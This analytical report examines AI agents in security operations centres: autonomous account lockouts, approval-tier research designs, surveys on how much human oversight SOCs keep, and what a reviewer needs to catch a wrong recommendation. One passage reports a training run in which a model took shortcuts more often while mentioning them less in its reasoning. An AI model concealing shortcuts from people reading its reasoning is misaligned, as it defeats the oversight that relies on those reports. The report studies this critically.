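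Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in Cortex* (2026) similarly promotes "autonomous detection and remediation" and turning manual processes into workflows. Cortex's playbook settings let the person who builds a workflow decide whether it stops for approval and whether no response counts as approval. Two customers with the same licence could therefore differ greatly in how much human control they have and in who approves containment.

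### An agent that locks accounts by itself

Blackpoint's agent could handle an impossible-travel alert from start to finish. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) lists impossible travel, stolen sign-in tokens and hijacked business email among the high-confidence threats that the agent investigates and contains.

Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking* describes a machine-learning filter that first separates likely threats from noise. If the AI agent's confidence then exceeds a threshold for a known pattern, such as a suspicious login or inbox rule, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends the account's open sessions and logs its reasoning. If its confidence is too low, it passes the case and its reasoning to one of Blackpoint's analysts.

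The analyst therefore gets the doubtful cases, which is a reasonable use of their time, but no one reviews a lockout beforehand when the agent is confident, even if it is wrong. Most impossible-travel alerts are harmless, so avoiding wrongful lockouts depends heavily on how much the agent's investigation adds to the alert and on the threshold, which Blackpoint controls.

When a case does reach a person, staff at Blackpoint, a managed service, decide on the customer's behalf. Blackpoint sells mainly through managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. The analyst who judges the London and New York sign-ins may therefore work for a firm hired by the employer's IT provider. Blackpoint promises an analyst "who knows the environment", but to find out whether an employee flew to New York that morning, the analyst would probably have to call the service provider, who would have to call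 the client.

Blackpoint sensibly tested its agent before giving it authority. Its chief executive, Gagan Singh, told Fairfield that the agent only made recommendations "for a long time", while analysts compared each conclusion with what they would have done. This trial preceded the agent's move from Supervised to Conditional on Zeltser's scale.

As with Copilot Guided Response, the comparison measures agreement with analysts rather than whether the decisions were correct. If Blackpoint's analysts tend to lock out travellers by mistake, an agent that does the same will agree with them perfectly. Blackpoint also retrains the agent on analysts' decisions with every incident, so the version now in use is not the one it approved to act alone. Zeltser would reconsider that approval after a model change. Blackpoint does report continuing validation, which could catch a decline if it includes cases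 that the agent closed or contained alone.

Singh also said the only measure that "ultimately mattered" to him was time to containment, provided that quality held up. That condition is important because average containment time doesn't account for mistakes, so wrongly locking out an employee in 21 seconds would not worsen it.

The performance claims come only from Blackpoint. Its launch press release (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026) gives an average containment time of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds. The release puts the training data at nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches, while the company's blog post from the same day puts it at millions of accounts and thousands of breaches. The difference may just be careless marketing, but it is a reason to ask for the error rates before accepting the agent's lockouts. Neither document gives the share of lockouts that hit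 innocent employees, which is the figure a customer would need most.

### Two research designs that draw the line explicitly

Researchers have tried to state the boundary in rules that apply to any action. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, divide an agent's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Example | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searching logs | Nothing; the system records the query |
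| 2 | Quarantining an inbox | A second agent, the critic, accepts the reasoning |
| 3 | Disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network | An analyst clicks to approve |

The system divides the work in an unusual way. A neural network summarises who has been signing in to what, and a separate model, trained by trial and error, uses the summary to choose the next investigative step. The language model's only jobs are to explain the result to the analyst and, as the critic, to check that there is enough evidence for it. The system can't return a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources.

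The tiers are meant to let software do what someone can easily undo. Disabling our employee's account is reversible, so it should fall in tier 2 and run once the critic agrees. But Vallabhaneni and colleagues also write that the system can make no infrastructure change without a person's click, and that any configuration change needs human sign-off. On that reading, an analyst has to approve disabling the account. The two rules conflict, so a SOC would have to choose one before installing the system.

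How the actions are sorted into tiers is also debatable. Tier 3 is meant for irreversible actions, but it includes disconnecting a computer, which managed providers routinely reverse. A better reason for putting it there would be the disruption it can cause, as with the hospital's booking system.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether the tiers work. The trained model can choose four kinds of query or a final verdict, but not a containment action. On eight days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that were not used in training, it detected simulated attacks with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87. If tier 2 actions followed directly from verdicts of that quality, about one in eleven would affect something innocent unless the critic stopped it. The critic's check takes a median of 0.07 seconds, and Vallabhaneni and colleagues don't report how many bad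 actions it catches.

They also report that the full cycle, including human approval, takes a median of 6.3 seconds. But in their breakdown, the trigger takes 2.31 seconds, the written explanation 3.78 seconds, and everything else about a quarter of a second, which adds up to 6.33 seconds and leaves no time for a person. The figure measures the time until a recommendation reaches the analyst's screen. It excludes approval latency, the time between the request and the person's answer. If an analyst took five minutes to check the case, the whole cycle would last 306 seconds, and the software would account for about 2% of it.

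Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, use a score instead of fixed tiers. Their system proposes several explanations for an alert, discards those that don't fit the company's network, and ranks the possible responses with this formula:

score = α × containment − β × business impact

Containment is how well the action would stop the attack and business impact is how much it would disrupt the company. The weights α and β reflect the company's tolerance for risk. In the worked example, a finance employee's account makes an unusual request for access to a database server. With α at 0.7 and β at 0.3, the options come out as follows:

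| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's computer | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep watching | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The system recommends isolating the computer. A separate rule then sends responses with a high expected impact to an analyst and allows the rest to run automatically.

The separate rule has to provide most of the protection, because with these weights the formula would rank isolating the computer and disabling the account above watching, however much they harmed the business. If both had the maximum business impact of 1, isolation would still score 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.344 and disabling the account 0.288, both well above the 0.105 for watching.

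The formula also leaves out the probability that the attack is real, although the system estimates its confidence in each explanation (0.74 for stolen credentials, 0.21 for a harmless misconfiguration). If the confidence in an attack fell from 0.74 to 0.10 and the explanation still passed the network check, the ranking would not change. A rule that compared the two kinds of error would treat those cases very differently. So an action with a low business impact could run without approval even if the verdict behind it is probably wrong.

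In the example, the system rejects the harmless explanation because it finds no service or scheduled task associated with the employee. That is weak evidence, since the employee's manager might have assigned them to a new project that morning. A human reviewer can supply this kind of fact, but isolating the computer has an impact of only 0.15, so the decision might never reach a reviewer.

Roy and Singh tested the design on a sample of 5,000 recorded events from Los Alamos and an artificial network of 50 nodes. The system took about half a second to recommend a response. Every response was a dry run, so the test could not measure the effects of isolating the wrong computer. The impact scores were also simplified estimates. The design already sends high-impact responses to analysts, but Roy and Singh list adding "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" as future work.

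## How much authority security teams say they give to AI

Many products let customers decide what runs without approval, so product documentation can't show how much control a typical SOC keeps. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Large majorities of respondents say a person still approves what AI does, and very few report handing over everything. But the share who let AI take some action by itself varies widely, from 14% in one survey to 43% in another.

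### Forty-three per cent or fourteen

The higher figure comes from a survey that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, published the results in August. Of the 250 security leaders and practitioners who took part, 40% already run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out. On how much the AI may do, the answers were:

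| What the AI may do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Execute low-risk actions by itself | 30% |
| Execute medium-risk actions too | 13% |

The last two groups make up the 43%. Nobody reported full autonomy without supervision. Kohgadai's summary doesn't give the number of people who answered this question. If all 250 did, more than half the answers describe pilots or plans.

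ViB also asked how teams that use AI check its verdicts. Of these teams, 57% have a person review every verdict before closure, 40% have senior analysts spot-check a sample, 32% test the AI on labelled data or staged attacks, 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. These shares add up to 153%, so respondents could pick several answers, and some of the 40% that spot-check may also review every verdict.

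The other 43% of users therefore don't require a review of every verdict, so some may allow automatic closure, in which the agent closes alerts it judges benign without anyone seeing them. But there were only about 100 users. Even if ViB had drawn them at random, the 57% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The lower figure comes from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The research firm AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries for Darktrace in October and November 2025. Asked how autonomous AI is in their SOC, 14% chose "High", meaning AI "can act independently, including taking some remediation actions". Another 70% chose "Medium", where AI acts with human approval, and 13% chose "Low", where it only recommends. The remaining 3% said AI had no role or weren't sure.

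The surveys' wording seems to explain more of this gap than their denominators do, since dropping the 3% would leave the 14% almost unchanged. For example, a SOC might let software block known malicious addresses but require an analyst's approval before it disables an account. In ViB's survey, that SOC executes low-risk actions automatically. In Darktrace's, its manager could reasonably choose "Medium" rather than "High", since the important actions need approval. A manager who had given a standing authorisation months earlier might also count that as human approval.

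Some respondents may be wrong about their own software. For example, a customer who answers "Medium" may be running Microsoft's attack disruption, which disables accounts without human approval. The results may also differ partly because Kohgadai's came out about nine months after Darktrace's fieldwork.

### AI that no approval rule covers

An approval rule can only apply to AI that is part of an agreed process. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 444 people working in monitoring or security operations whether AI or machine learning was a defined part of their SOC's operations. 36% said yes, and another 43% said they used the tools outside the defined workflow. Together these give the survey's headline figure of 79% using AI. SANS, which published the survey, reports this as "79% of SOCs", but the respondents were individuals, and several could work in the same SOC.

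More than half of these users therefore work with AI outside any agreed process. Suppose an analyst pastes the London and New York sign-ins into a chatbot, reads that they look like business travel, and closes the alert. The case record shows a human verdict, and the SOC's manager could truthfully say in a survey that people make every decision, even if the analyst never checked the chatbot's answer.

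The published adoption figures also depend on what counts as AI. SANS's 79% could include a SOC with a ten-year-old machine-learning detector. The same SOC might be missing from ViB's 40%, because its manager might not think of the detector when asked about running AI in the SOC.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a second, broader SANS survey of AI in security, with 536 respondents whose organisations all use AI or plan to. Of these organisations, 41% have strict policies governing the use of generative AI for security tasks, while 39% use it informally with no policy. Among those using AI, 7% described their deployment as "Fully Autonomous", meaning it operates with very little oversight. That option was on a maturity scale with "Mature Production" and "Mission-Critical", so a team that fitted more than one description had to choose one.

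In the same survey, 63% said AI had fallen significantly short in detecting or responding to threats, up from 45% the year before. The common complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new kinds of attack, and confident but wrong output. These percentages are shares of respondents, not error rates, since a team might report a significant shortcoming after one serious mistake in 10,000 alerts or after a hundred mistakes in a week.

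Bromiley also asked how often an AI security tool had steered the team in the wrong direction over the past year. About two-thirds said at least once, including 9% who said more than 20 times, and 32% said never. Some of that 32% may have excellent tools, but others may not have noticed the mistakes, since a team that closes alerts without checking the AI's conclusion has few chances to find out that it was wrong. Only 25% of respondents track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches.

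The most common ways of validating AI in this survey were periodic reviews (52%), incident post-mortems (49%), and running the AI in parallel with traditional systems (41%). All three can reveal a bad agent, but none requires a person to review a verdict before it takes effect.

### Who pays for the surveys

Companies that sell AI to SOCs commission many of these surveys. Prophet Security commissioned ViB's survey, and the figures are self-reported, as Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) points out, though Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) promotes the survey as "vendor-neutral" and independently conducted.

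A sponsor can influence how readers interpret a survey without falsifying anything. In an August 2026 article, Darktrace wrote that 86% of security professionals don't allow AI to take "even small remediation actions without human oversight". The 86% includes everyone who didn't choose "High", even those who weren't sure. The question also didn't mention small actions. Darktrace, which sells software that can respond to attacks autonomously, then argued that taking people out of the loop would save time.

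Torq, which sells SOC automation, commissioned Sapio Research to survey more than 450 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other SOC leaders in four countries. According to Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), 72% of teams are comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity and below. That figure measures comfort rather than practice. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) reports that 92% were confident in AI for containment, but only 37% were using it for that. The 37% doesn't separate AI that acts alone from AI that waits for human approval.

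The severity of an incident, which Torq asked about, is also different from the risk of an action, which ViB asked about. For example, a medium-severity alert on a hospital's booking account might call for a high-risk action that could close the hospital to new patients.

Torq, which sells a product that it says gives security teams enough control, blames the gap between confidence and use on tools that don't. Another explanation is that managers risk nothing by saying they are confident in a questionnaire, but could lose their jobs if they let software disable the chief executive's account.

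Results that are awkward for a sponsor deserve more weight. Prophet Security sells its product partly on the time it saves, and having a person review every verdict reduces that saving, so the company had little obvious reason to exaggerate the 57%.

The SANS surveys draw on practitioners across several industries, but they have vendor sponsors, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security. SANS also sells training, which both reports recommend. Swimlane, an automation vendor, distributes Crowley's report and says in its *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) that the report points to gaps "that AI-powered automation is built to close".

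Academic researchers have trouble filling this gap because SOC staff are busy and often bound by confidentiality. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, recruited only six professionals for a survey on AI in SOCs. They then tested whether language models could stand in for the missing respondents. The models answered consistently, but their answers varied less than the experts' and systematically diverged from them. A larger sample of simulated analysts would therefore have reduced the random error without correcting this bias.

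### Leaders and analysts give different answers

Darktrace published its autonomy question by role, and the answers differ considerably:

| Level of AI autonomy | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: acts independently | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: acts with human approval | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: only recommends | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
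| None | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

CISOs are twice as likely as threat analysts to say that AI acts alone. Darktrace suggests that leaders believe they have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. The gap is even bigger for AI that only makes recommendations, which 5% of CISOs report, compared with 27% of analysts.

Analysts probably know more than CISOs on this point, because they are likely to receive the approval requests and will notice if none arrive. A CISO is more likely to know what the company bought. The two could give different answers about the same product and both be right if it has an account-containment feature that nobody has switched on. The CISO may know more about other questions, such as whether the contract with a hired provider includes a standing authorisation.

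Darktrace's 14% mostly reflects leaders' answers. Operators, analysts and incident responders made up 8% of the sample, or about 120 people, so the 9% of threat analysts who chose "High" may be only about 11 people. The gap on "only recommends" is probably too large to be due to chance. But Darktrace doesn't report matching CISOs with analysts at the same companies, so some of the gap may come from differences between companies.

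Exabeam (2025), another security vendor, found a similar divide in a Sapio Research survey of 1,000 security professionals in 17 countries. Across all teams, 29% trusted AI to act on its own, but only 10% of analysts did. ITPro's *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams* puts the figure for executives at 38%. Exabeam deliberately left "AI" undefined, so an executive might have had a new agent in mind and an analyst a detector that kept producing false alarms. The survey also asked about trust, and an analyst who distrusts AI may still work in a SOC that lets it act.

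Both SANS surveys gave senior leaders a separate questionnaire. In Bromiley's survey, 50% of leaders said they had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners asked the same question. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception, but with only 57 leaders, the margin of error on their figure is about 13 points, nearly as large as the gap. Crowley's 69 leaders were also more positive than practitioners about management's attention to staffing, which suggests leaders' optimism isn't specific to AI.

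Leaders aren't always more enthusiastic than practitioners. A survey of 500 people by the research firm Omdia, presented in Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), found executives 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. In a later article, Rapid7 described the same ratio as concern about how AI vendors handle security data, and contrasted worried executives with confident "frontline SOC teams". Only 3% of the sample, about 15 people, were threat hunters or incident responders. The later article mainly compares executives with managers, so it can't show what analysts think.

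### Analysts may not want to share the work

Most of Darktrace's respondents say that AI prepares an action and a person approves it. Analysts may prefer a different arrangement. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred work that was either entirely human or fully automated, and expressed little desire for anything in between.

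This is an unusually large academic survey of the people who do the work, and its results count against action approval, which falls between doing the work oneself and leaving it to the agent. One plausible reason is that approvers don't run the investigation but must still reconstruct enough of the case to judge it, and are responsible for the result. Analysts may prefer to do the work themselves if checking it properly takes nearly as long, and may prefer never to see the request if it doesn't seem worth checking.

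Someone who dislikes approving requests may still check each one, so we can't infer from this preference how carefully analysts work. The analysts were also answering about automation in general, which includes fixed playbooks. Tilbury and Flowerday take the result as a reason to introduce automation gradually, and warn that analysts in heavily automated SOCs risk automation bias and complacency.

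An earlier review of the research, *Humans and Automation*, recommends more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, with analysts overseeing the ambiguous ones. A SOC could reconcile this with what analysts want by assigning each type of alert entirely to an agent or a person. An agent might handle every routine spam report, while a person investigates every suspicious sign-in by a finance director. That would avoid tedious approvals, but no person would review the agent's work, so the SOC would need some other way to find the agent's mistakes.

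### What a truthful answer leaves open

The ViB and Darktrace surveys had different sponsors and used different questions, but both suggest that most teams say they require human approval for at least the riskier containment actions. Surveys are reasonable evidence of stated policy, but much weaker evidence of whether the person approving an action checks it first.

SOCs with very different practices can truthfully report that they review every verdict before closure, and all of them would fall within ViB's 57%. In one SOC, analysts might open the logs, look for a VPN or a flight booking, and overturn 6% of verdicts. In another, an analyst might select forty cases at the end of a shift and close them together.

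Time spent on oversight is a slightly better clue. According to Torq, the average analyst spends 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI outputs. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, that is enough for about 34 checks. But the respondents were leaders, who may not know how their analysts spend the week, and some of those hours could go to tuning the software or fixing its mistakes.

People closer to the work may not know the answer either. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) studied a software company rather than a SOC. In one group of ten people asked whether AI could execute actions and under what control, one said it acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it couldn't act, and four weren't sure. In a different group, 32 of 33 people ticked at least one item on a list of capabilities, such as editing files or running commands. Verì treats the two results separately because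 a tool that can run commands may or may not need someone's approval to run them.

Researchers could improve the questionnaire by asking respondents how many verdicts they overturned last month. The SOC's own software could provide a more reliable count and show how long each request waited for approval. Even a complete record would be ambiguous, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be rubber-stamping, or the agent may have made no mistakes that month. To tell the difference, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. One way is to mix deliberately wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects.

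## What a reviewer would need in order to check an agent's recommendation

To catch a wrong recommendation, a reviewer usually needs facts that aren't on the approval screen. Suppose a company's infrastructure team moves its nightly backups to a new cloud storage provider one afternoon. Between 01:00 and 02:00 that night, the company's file server sends the first backup, 200 GB of encrypted data, to an outside address it has never contacted. An agent finds no employee signed in to the server, wrongly concludes that an intruder is stealing data, and recommends isolating the server.

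### What would expose the mistake

A typical approval screen would show the server's name, the verdict, the size, time and destination of the transfer, a paragraph of reasons, and a button that isolates the server. Everything on it is accurate except the verdict. To find the mistake, the analyst has to look elsewhere:

| Where to look | What it shows in this case | What remains open | Rough time |
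|---|---|---|---|
| Asset record | The server runs nightly backups, and the infrastructure team owns it | Whether this transfer is the backup | 2–5 minutes |
| Change schedule | The team planned to switch storage providers today | Whether the data is going to the company's own storage account | 5–15 minutes |
| Backup software's log | A job began at 01:00 and has sent 200 GB to this address | Whether an intruder set up the job | 5–20 minutes |
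| The server's owner | The owner set up the job and recognises the storage account | Very little, if the right person answers | Minutes by day, possibly hours at night |

The times are estimates for a company that keeps good records. No single record is enough to answer the question. An intruder might well choose a backup server because large transfers from it look normal, and might rent storage from the same provider the company uses. The best evidence would come from asking the owner, who is probably asleep.

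Many companies would need longer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, observes that much of the important context sits in work orders, manuals and handover notes. It often exists but is hard to find because companies scatter it across tools and name things inconsistently. If the change schedule lists a server as "Finance Files" and the alert gives only its numeric address, searching the schedule for that address finds nothing.

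The first three checks in the table take 12 to 40 minutes in total. Kohgadai reports that in the ViB survey, a thorough investigation of an alert takes a median of about 45 minutes and an average of 75. Checking this recommendation properly could therefore take almost as long as investigating without an agent.

Waiting can also do harm. If this is theft, another 100 GB leaves during a half-hour check. If it is a backup, isolating the server cuts employees off from their files and leaves the company without that night's copy. The analyst could instead block only the destination address, which would stop a theft and keep the server available while someone phones the owner. But the analyst can't choose that option on a screen that offers only "approve" and "reject".

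### Three kinds of checking

A reviewer can check that the cited evidence exists, that it supports the verdict, and that nothing decisive is missing.

Checking that the evidence exists is usually easy. The analyst opens the network log and confirms that the server sent 200 GB to that address. This catches invented or misread evidence, but it would not help here, because the agent reported the transfer correctly.

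Judging whether the evidence supports the verdict takes more thought. Evidence supports a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is true than when it is false. If the only two possibilities are theft and backup, then

odds of theft after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | theft) / P(evidence | backup).

Suppose one in fifty large overnight transfers to a new address is theft, so the odds of theft start at 1 to 49. If 95% of thefts and 95% of backups use encryption, the likelihood ratio is 1, so encryption doesn't change the odds, even if it sounds suspicious. The hour adds little evidence, since companies often run backups at night. An analyst who reasons this way would see that the agent's case is weak, but still wouldn't know that the transfer is a backup.

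To check the recommendation, the analyst has to find what is missing from the evidence. Suppose the backup log contains a matching job for 99% of real backups and 1% of thefts. Finding a matching job would lower the probability of theft from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 4,900. If the agent never looked for one, the analyst would be missing a fact that outweighs all the evidence on the screen.

Finding no backup job in the log would raise the odds of theft to about 2 to 1, provided the search would have found a job if there were one. If the analyst searched for the server's address but the log lists only its name, the search would find nothing whether or not a job existed, and the odds should stay at 1 to 49. An approval screen might show both results as "no backup job found".

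Checking for what the agent missed is the hardest kind of checking because nobody can list everything it might have missed. An analyst can check all of the perhaps five pieces of evidence the agent cites, but knowing where to look for omissions takes knowledge of the company. Some designs make omissions even harder to see. In the workflow Eilertsen and colleagues built, the model call that gives the verdict receives only a summary from an earlier call, not the logs. If the summary omits the backup job, the verdict's reasons will omit it too.

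The tests by Tsegai and colleagues suggest that missing evidence is a common cause of wrong verdicts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five common agent designs they tested, but the best single design caught only 134. The logs therefore contained enough evidence to identify most of the attacks, and one investigation often found what another had missed.

Empty searches contributed to many of the missed attacks. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Across all five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. A reviewer who spot-checked these closures would find about four in five correct and might conclude that an empty search is a good reason to close an alert.

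### Why a written rationale is weak evidence

In the ViB survey, 41% of respondents named a lack of explainability or transparent reasoning as a barrier to using AI in the SOC. A written rationale helps by giving the analyst specific claims to look up, but an agent can write one as fluently for a wrong verdict as for a right one. The rationale also may not describe how the agent reached its verdict. For example, an agent might call a data transfer theft because most similar alerts in its training data were theft, but cite the transfer's size and hour as its reasons.

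Google found a related problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of earning a good score without doing the task properly, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

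A reader of the model's reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the rate for SOC agents could be very different. But the model left some shortcuts unmentioned even at the start, so a rationale that shows no shortcuts doesn't prove that the agent investigated carefully. A vendor that trained an agent to write reasons that analysts like could create the same problem, because analysts can only penalise the flaws they can see.

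Having an agent review its own reasoning is not a reliable way to check its recommendation. When Tsegai and colleagues tested a design that included this kind of self-review, the review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones. A separate judging agent in their improved design corrected 31 proposed verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. A human reviewer who only rereads the agent's rationale may be closer to the self-reviewing agent than to the separate judge.

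Running the same investigation several times does not help much. One design ran three investigations of each alert and took the majority verdict, and it missed 54.2% of attacks, more than a design with a single short investigation. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester quoted by Vectra AI, reasonably finds it hard to trust technology that "won't always answer in the same way", but consistent answers can also be wrong.

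Agents also read text that attackers can write, so an intruder may be able to influence both the verdict and the reasons for it.

### How often there is an error to catch

Weak checking would matter much less if agents were almost never wrong. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly measuring how often they are wrong. The team, at Amazon Web Services, replayed 129 patterns from past security incidents, with variations, in test cloud environments to produce 794 cases. Security engineers labelled each case with the correct verdict and the facts a thorough investigation should find.

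Amazon's own agent detected 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) and correctly identified 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%), so about one verdict in eight was wrong.

Begimher and colleagues report that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. This comparison is weak evidence that the agent detects more attacks than people do, though it may well do so. The human figures come from unspecified "SOC operational data" covering an unstated number of analysts and alerts, not from analysts working on the same 794 cases. The agent's results for each type of attack also imply about 100 false alarms instead of 85, which would make its rejection rate about 69%, just below the human range.

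The agent made the most errors where its logs were least informative. It rejected only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files, because its logs recorded actions in the cloud account but not the programs running on each machine. A human reviewer with the same logs would have had the same difficulty.

The benchmark also measured what share of the expected facts beyond the alert the agent found. The overall figure given for true attacks is 41.9%, but that is also the highest figure for any of the four attack types. The lowest is 18.0%, so the real average must be below 41.9%, at about 34% if each case counts equally. The scoring compared wording and may have missed some paraphrases. Even so, the agent usually reached the right verdict with most of the expected facts missing from its report. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a right verdict came from a complete investigation, or that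 an incomplete investigation led to a wrong verdict.

How many mistakes a reviewer sees depends on how common attacks are. In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are attacks. The table applies the agent's published error rates to a queue in which 1% are:

| Alerts | "Malicious" verdicts | Of these, wrong | "Benign" verdicts | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench: 475 attacks among 794 | 546 | 85 (16%) | 248 | 14 (6%) |
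| Queue with 10 attacks among 1,000 | 273 | 263 (96%) | 727 | 0.3 (0.04%) |

On the second queue, most of the containment recommendations an analyst reviewed would be wrong, and about one in 2,500 closures would be a missed attack. Begimher and colleagues designed their false alarms to resemble attacks, so an agent would probably reject a larger share of the false alarms on an ordinary queue. But it would have to reject more than 99% of them before most of its "malicious" verdicts were right.

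### Incomplete investigations

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can fully investigate an attack once they know something is wrong. They broke into ten cloud servers and gave each of 23 models copies of the servers' disks and the alerts from their security software. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts. The rest left traces that triggered no alert, such as a changed settings file that would let the attacker back in.

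The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 79.0% for finding the problems and 65.7% for planning how to fix them, excluding one range on which it refused to work. No model found and fixed everything on any range. Agents tended to follow the alerts and stop there, so they were better at finding malicious files and processes (75.4% on average) than at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder return (58.8%).

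The repair plans often began correctly but stopped too early. An agent might remove a malicious program but never recommend changing the passwords the intruder had stolen. A person who approved that action would be right to do so, but might wrongly believe the incident was over. Because every server in the test had been attacked, SecRespond can't show how often agents would mistake a backup for data theft.

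Wang and colleagues also gave some models a written routine based on the practice of a real incident response team. Claude Opus 4.7's score for detecting attackers' ways back in rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points on one range, probably because the model stopped at the end of the routine. Human reviewers could have the same trouble with a checklist, which can remind them to check the change schedule but can't cover every possible explanation.

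Agents did far worse with no alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether five models could find malicious events in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records without hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

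Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, said in a press release that the same model detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per category, and that none of 11 models passed. The figures probably differ so much because averaging across categories gives a category with a few events as much weight as one with thousands. Simbian sells a SOC product, so it has an interest in showing that models need additional software. It told SecurityBrief US that it had reached 95% accuracy in customers' SOCs using some of these techniques, but when nearly all alerts are harmless, a system can be highly accurate and still miss most attacks.

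The 3.8% is mainly relevant to evidence that agents miss, because an agent that finds little without a hint is unlikely to notice a decisive fact that the alert doesn't point to. It is not an estimate of how often SOC agents get verdicts right, since this task is harder than judging an alert.

Newer models do much better than older ones when someone tells them what to look for. The best model in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which asks about attacks recorded in Microsoft security logs, scored 0.606 out of 1. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public investigation contest run by the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. The tests differ, so the gap between their scores is only a rough sign of progress.

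The models may have earned some of those points by recalling answers, since the contest's questions and answers have been public for years. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% without access to any data. Claude Fable 5 scored only 14.6% that way, so most of its score probably came from investigating. But 23 of the 31 questions included answers to earlier ones, and every question specified what to find. A current agent might well find the answer in minutes if asked "Is this transfer a scheduled backup?", but nobody asked that question in the backup case.

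### Agreement with an experienced analyst

Most SOCs can't replay attacks with known answers, so they compare the agent's verdicts with an analyst's. Kohgadai reports how often AI users in the ViB survey said that verdicts matched what an experienced analyst would conclude:

| Agreement with an experienced analyst | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 30% |
| 70–89% | 44% |
| 50–69% | 22% |
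| Not measured | 4% |

Like those from Blackpoint's trial of its agent, these figures measure how often the agent and the analyst agree, not how often they are right. If neither checks the change schedule, both may mistake the backup for data theft.

An agent that agrees with an analyst on 80 of 100 alerts may be as accurate as the analyst or much less accurate. Suppose the analyst is right about 90 of the alerts. If the analyst's 10 mistakes are all among the 20 alerts on which they disagree, the agent is also right about 90. If the 10 mistakes are all among the alerts on which they agree, the agent makes the same mistakes and is also wrong about the 20 disagreements, so it is right about only 70.

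Agreement is also likely by chance when attacks are rare. Two people who each closed a random 99% of alerts would agree on about 98% of them. A SOC would learn more by measuring agreement separately for alerts that turned out to be attacks, though it might have only a few of those in a year.

When an agent and an analyst disagree, the agent isn't always wrong. The security engineers who labelled the SIR-Bench cases agreed with each other on 94.2% of verdicts, so an agent that matches an analyst 90% of the time may agree with them nearly as often as a colleague would. If a SOC shows analysts the agent's verdict before they reach their own, they may simply accept it, which raises agreement without making the agent or the analysts more accurate.

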